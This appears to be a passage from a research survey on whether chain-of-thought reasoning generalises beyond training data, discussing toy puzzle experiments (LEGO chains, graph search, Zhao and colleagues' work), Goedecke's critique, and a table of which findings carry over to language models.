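This is only an upper limit on the test loss. When the training and test distributions don't overlap, the limit is at least $2B$, which rules nothing out because the loss never exceeds $B$. Five-step and 160-step LEGO chains don't overlap either, yet the model that Yu Huang and colleagues (2025) trained on five-step additions was nearly perfect at 160 steps. So a model can fail outside its training distribution, but it doesn't always.

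In the blog post *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, Goedecke argues that a model with about 600,000 parameters is too small to support conclusions about reasoning models. The puzzle also involves only computation, in Goedecke's view, since the model never has to choose between approaches or abandon one. Goedecke adds that Zhao and colleagues never compare their models with people, who also struggle outside their own fields.

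The current version of the paper partly answers the objection about size. It includes models of up to 3 billion parameters trained from scratch and fine-tuned versions of LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B-Instruct, and all show similar trends. But the two fine-tuned models learned the puzzle from the same kind of narrow data. Their failures show that narrow training can produce narrow skills even in a large model, but leave open how far skills from broad pretraining extend. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure how much a test question differs from a commercial model's undisclosed training data.

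Goedecke's objection about choice also applies to LEGO and permutation puzzles. It is weaker against the work on graph search, where the model must back out of dead ends, although the model still follows a fixed procedure.

Other puzzle experiments give more mixed results on how models handle problems outside their training data. Pengmei's model followed relations perfectly for combinations of items that were absent from its training. Ran-Milo's one-layer model, trained on walks of at most four steps, generalised to walks of 11. In both cases, as in the LEGO proof, the new problems reused a step that the model had been trained on in many combinations.

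Zhao's models had only two operations and at most three sequences to learn from, so they could do well in training by memorizing whole sequences. This may be why they never learned to treat the operations separately. One could test this by training models on most of the 400 possible pairs of 20 operations and seeing whether they still fail on the rest. Adding about 0.015 percent of data from the sequence missing from training was also enough for the model to learn it quickly.

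### Which findings carry over?

Experiments on pretrained models already support some findings, though mostly with small models on artificial tasks. Other findings lead to predictions that researchers could test in a language model. The rest depend on details of the toy setting.

| Finding from the puzzles | Status | Evidence or next test |
|---|---|---|
| Easier problems help outcome rewards teach harder ones | Supported | Reward training of Qwen and Llama models |
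| Later steps use the values written earlier | Supported on lookup tasks | Activation swaps in Qwen3-4B |
| Networks can combine operations in pairs within one pass | Supported after fine-tuning | Probes and activation swaps in GPT-2 and Pythia |
| Irrelevant clauses dilute attention and limit chain length | Suggests an experiment | Add irrelevant facts to a prompt, then restore the lost attention |
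| Attention learns only once the output layer is partly trained | Suggests an experiment | Compare saved versions of a model from throughout pretraining |
| Practising a step in many combinations makes it reusable | Suggests an experiment | Vary the number of operations in Zhao's puzzle |
| One neuron learns each pair of operation and value | Tied to the toy setting | Depends on a single layer and a special activation function |
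| Solvable length grows as a power of vocabulary size | Tied to the toy setting | Depends on separate weights for every variable name |
| Reward training stalls beyond a specific chain length | Tied to the toy setting | The exact length depends on a frozen, perfect update rule |
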